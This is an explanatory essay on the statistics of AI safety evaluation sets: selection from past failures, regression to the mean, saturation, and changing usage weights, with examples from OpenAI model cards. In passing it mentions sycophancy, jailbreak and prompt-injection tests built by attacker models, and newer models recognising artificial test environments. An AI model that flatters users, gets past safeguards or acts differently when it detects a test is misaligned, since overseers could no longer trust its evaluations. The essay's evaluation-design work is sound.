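A fixed set can give results close to those from real use. OpenAI tested for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, with messages that resemble production traffic and could draw a bad response. The average sycophancy score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. However, this was one large change in a behaviour that OpenAI had specifically trained against, so it is weak evidence about smaller or unexpected changes.

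### Failures that disappear on a second run

An unchanged model can seem to improve when it is retested on prompts it previously failed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of responding unsafely to each of 1,000 prompts. A benchmark builder runs it once and keeps the roughly 100 prompts it fails as the test set. When the builder runs the same model on that set, it fails on only about 10 prompts, so its failure rate appears to drop from 100% to 10%. But it would also fail on about 90 of the roughly 900 discarded prompts, so its total across all 1,000 prompts would still be about 100.

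This is regression to the mean. The builder selected prompts partly for bad luck on the first run, and the bad luck does not repeat. Most models fail more consistently on some prompts than on others, which makes the effect smaller. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model fails on prompt i. The prompt enters the set with probability pᵢ and fails again with probability pᵢ, so the failure rate to expect on the second run is about

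Σ pᵢ²/Σ pᵢ

where both sums run over all the original prompts. In each of these cases, the model fails on about 100 of 1,000 prompts in the first run:

| Chance of failure | Failures when the selected 100 run again |
|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 10 |
| 100% on 50 prompts, 5.3% on the other 950 | 53 |
| 100% on 100 prompts, 0% on the other 900 | 100 |

Random errors by the judge have the same effect, because a safe response that the judge flags by accident will usually pass next time. Errors that the judge makes consistently will recur. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and translating such text does not break its rules. A set built from recorded failures can accumulate such mistakes, so people should check the labels before adding items.

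The simplest remedy for regression to the mean is to run the old model again on the finished set and ignore the responses that the builder used for selection. In the first case, the old model's new baseline would be 10%, and an equally unsafe new model would get the same score.

Running the old model a second time removes the effect of luck, but that model is still at a disadvantage because the set was built from its failures. In the second case, suppose a new model also has 50 prompts on which it always fails, but different ones, and a 5.3% chance of failing on each of the others. Both models fail on 10% of the 1,000 prompts. On the selected 100, the old model fails on about 53 and the new one on about 8.

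Running each prompt several times before selection makes the set more stable. If the builder runs each prompt five times and keeps those that fail at least three times, only about nine of the 1,000 prompts remain in the first case. In the second case, the 50 consistent failures remain, along with one or two others, but the discarded prompts account for about half of all the model's failures. A builder who cares about occasional failures has to measure them separately.

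Fresh prompts avoid both problems. If the builder draws another 1,000 prompts from the same source without looking at either model's results, each model fails on about 100. Setting aside a random part of the original prompts before running any model works equally well. An unselected comparison set has to be much larger when failures are rare, but it shows whether a better score on the difficult prompts extends to ordinary ones. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has published estimates from representative conversations alongside the scores on challenging prompts.

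### New models with different failures

Choosing items by past results assumes that future models will fail on roughly the same items. OpenAI's extremism prompts are a counterexample. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored perfectly on them, so a builder who removed every item on which these models agreed would have removed the whole category. GPT-5.5 then failed on 7.5%. OpenAI writes that most of GPT-5.5's declines were not statistically significant, but doesn't say whether this one was.

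A change in training can also move failures from one category to another. For GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to judge whether their own output would be safe, instead of mainly deciding whether to refuse the user's request. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main was significantly better on violent and non-violent wrongdoing but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI attributes the improvements to the new training but does not explain the declines. A set made only of GPT-4o's failures would have shown the improvements more reliably than the declines, because it would have omitted the prompts GPT-4o handled well.

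Item response theory does not avoid this dependence. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models researchers used to estimate them. Adaptive testing could make the problem worse. When a new model responds safely to difficult items, its estimated safety rises, and the test moves further from easy items. If the model fails on requests that were easy for older models, the test may never include those requests. Adding some randomly chosen items to every test would give the evaluator a chance to notice such failures.

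In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, DISCO also lost most of its advantage on models much stronger than those it had learned from. The tests used exam questions, and a model's general ability probably explains many of its mistakes on those. Safety also depends on policies and training methods that a developer can change between releases, so past safety failures may predict future ones less well than past exam mistakes do.

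When the failures do change, the older models are at a disadvantage. For one test in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse fewer of these prompts, which it expected because the attackers targeted earlier models. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. This helps show whether Astra also learned to refuse unfamiliar attacks, but it does not make the comparison fair to the older models.

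Another test in the same card is fairer because the attackers adapt to each model's answers. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in n attempts. This standard is demanding, since a model that withstands 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

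### Replacing items without losing the comparison

Difficult sets can saturate quickly too. In August 2025, the more deliberate version of GPT-5 scored at least 0.995 in every category of OpenAI's jailbreak test, and by March 2026 the company had replaced the test with a harder one. It also retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. GPT-6 Astra already scores 99.99% on one part of the newer tests.

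A model may do well on an old set because its developer trained it on similar items. The prompt-injection tests in the GPT-5.4 card came from the same data used to train the model, so OpenAI cautions that they do not show how well it resists new attacks. OpenAI also finds that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, making it easier to recognise as a test.

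Replacing the items creates a different problem if the builder uses only the latest model's failures each time. Suppose three successive models consistently fail on 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.2% of ordinary conversations. Each new model fixes half of its predecessor's failures and adds none. If the builder tests each new model on its predecessor's failures, the second and third models both score 50%. There appears to be no progress, although the failure rate has halved twice.

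To compare scores across versions of a set, the builder has to run at least one model on both versions. OpenAI reruns earlier models for the comparisons in each new card, which makes the scores within a card easier to compare. Saving the old responses also helps, because the builder can regrade them when the policy or the judge changes. For example, between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI changed its main measure from whether the output was unsafe to whether the model's response and actions followed its safety policies. If the same responses get a different score under the new measure, the difference comes from the grading rather than the model.

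A saturated set may still be worth running. It can no longer be used to rank good models, but a sudden drop in a model's score is a useful warning, as with GPT-5.5's drop on extremism.

### When usage changes

Frequency-weighted sets go out of date when people start to use a product differently. Suppose a company's old model fails on 0.02% of ordinary chats and 0.5% of agent tasks. The new model halves both rates, but agent tasks grow from 5% to 20% of use, with ordinary chats making up the rest. The overall failure rate rises from 0.044% to 0.058%, while a set weighted by the old usage would show it falling to 0.022%.

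| Model | Mix of use | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 44 |
| New | Old | 22 |
| New | New | 58 |

The new model is twice as safe on the same work, yet the product's failure rate rises by almost a third. Let wᵢ and uᵢ be the old weights and verdicts, and wᵢ′ and uᵢ′ the new ones. The change in the weighted failure rate is then

R′ − R = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ′ − uᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)uᵢ′

The first sum, −22 in this example, is the effect of the new model. The second, +36, is the effect of the new mix of use. A buyer choosing between models needs the first sum, while a company planning for next month's incidents needs the total.

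OpenAI's estimates for harassment are difficult to compare for this reason. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2's traffic and estimated that the new model would produce about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. It later replayed GPT-5.4's traffic and estimated about 56 for GPT-5.5. That is about a fifth higher than the forecast for GPT-5.4, but about 12% lower than the rate of 63.4 measured for GPT-5.4 in production. The two forecasts used different traffic, and the production rate comes from real use rather than simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulations can have significant biases.

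OpenAI recommends a fixed set of production conversations as one way to make models easier to compare. The company can run both models on that set and draw a separate, recent sample to estimate the current failure rate. If only the shares of known categories have changed, the builder can instead keep the old verdicts and update the weights. In the example, this requires only the new model's two failure rates and the new share of agent tasks.

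Updating the weights does not work if the requests within a category have become harder, or if people ask for things that the old set does not contain. A small random sample of new conversations helps the builder detect both, by comparing failure rates within each category and counting the requests that fit none of the old categories. If many do not fit, the set needs new items.
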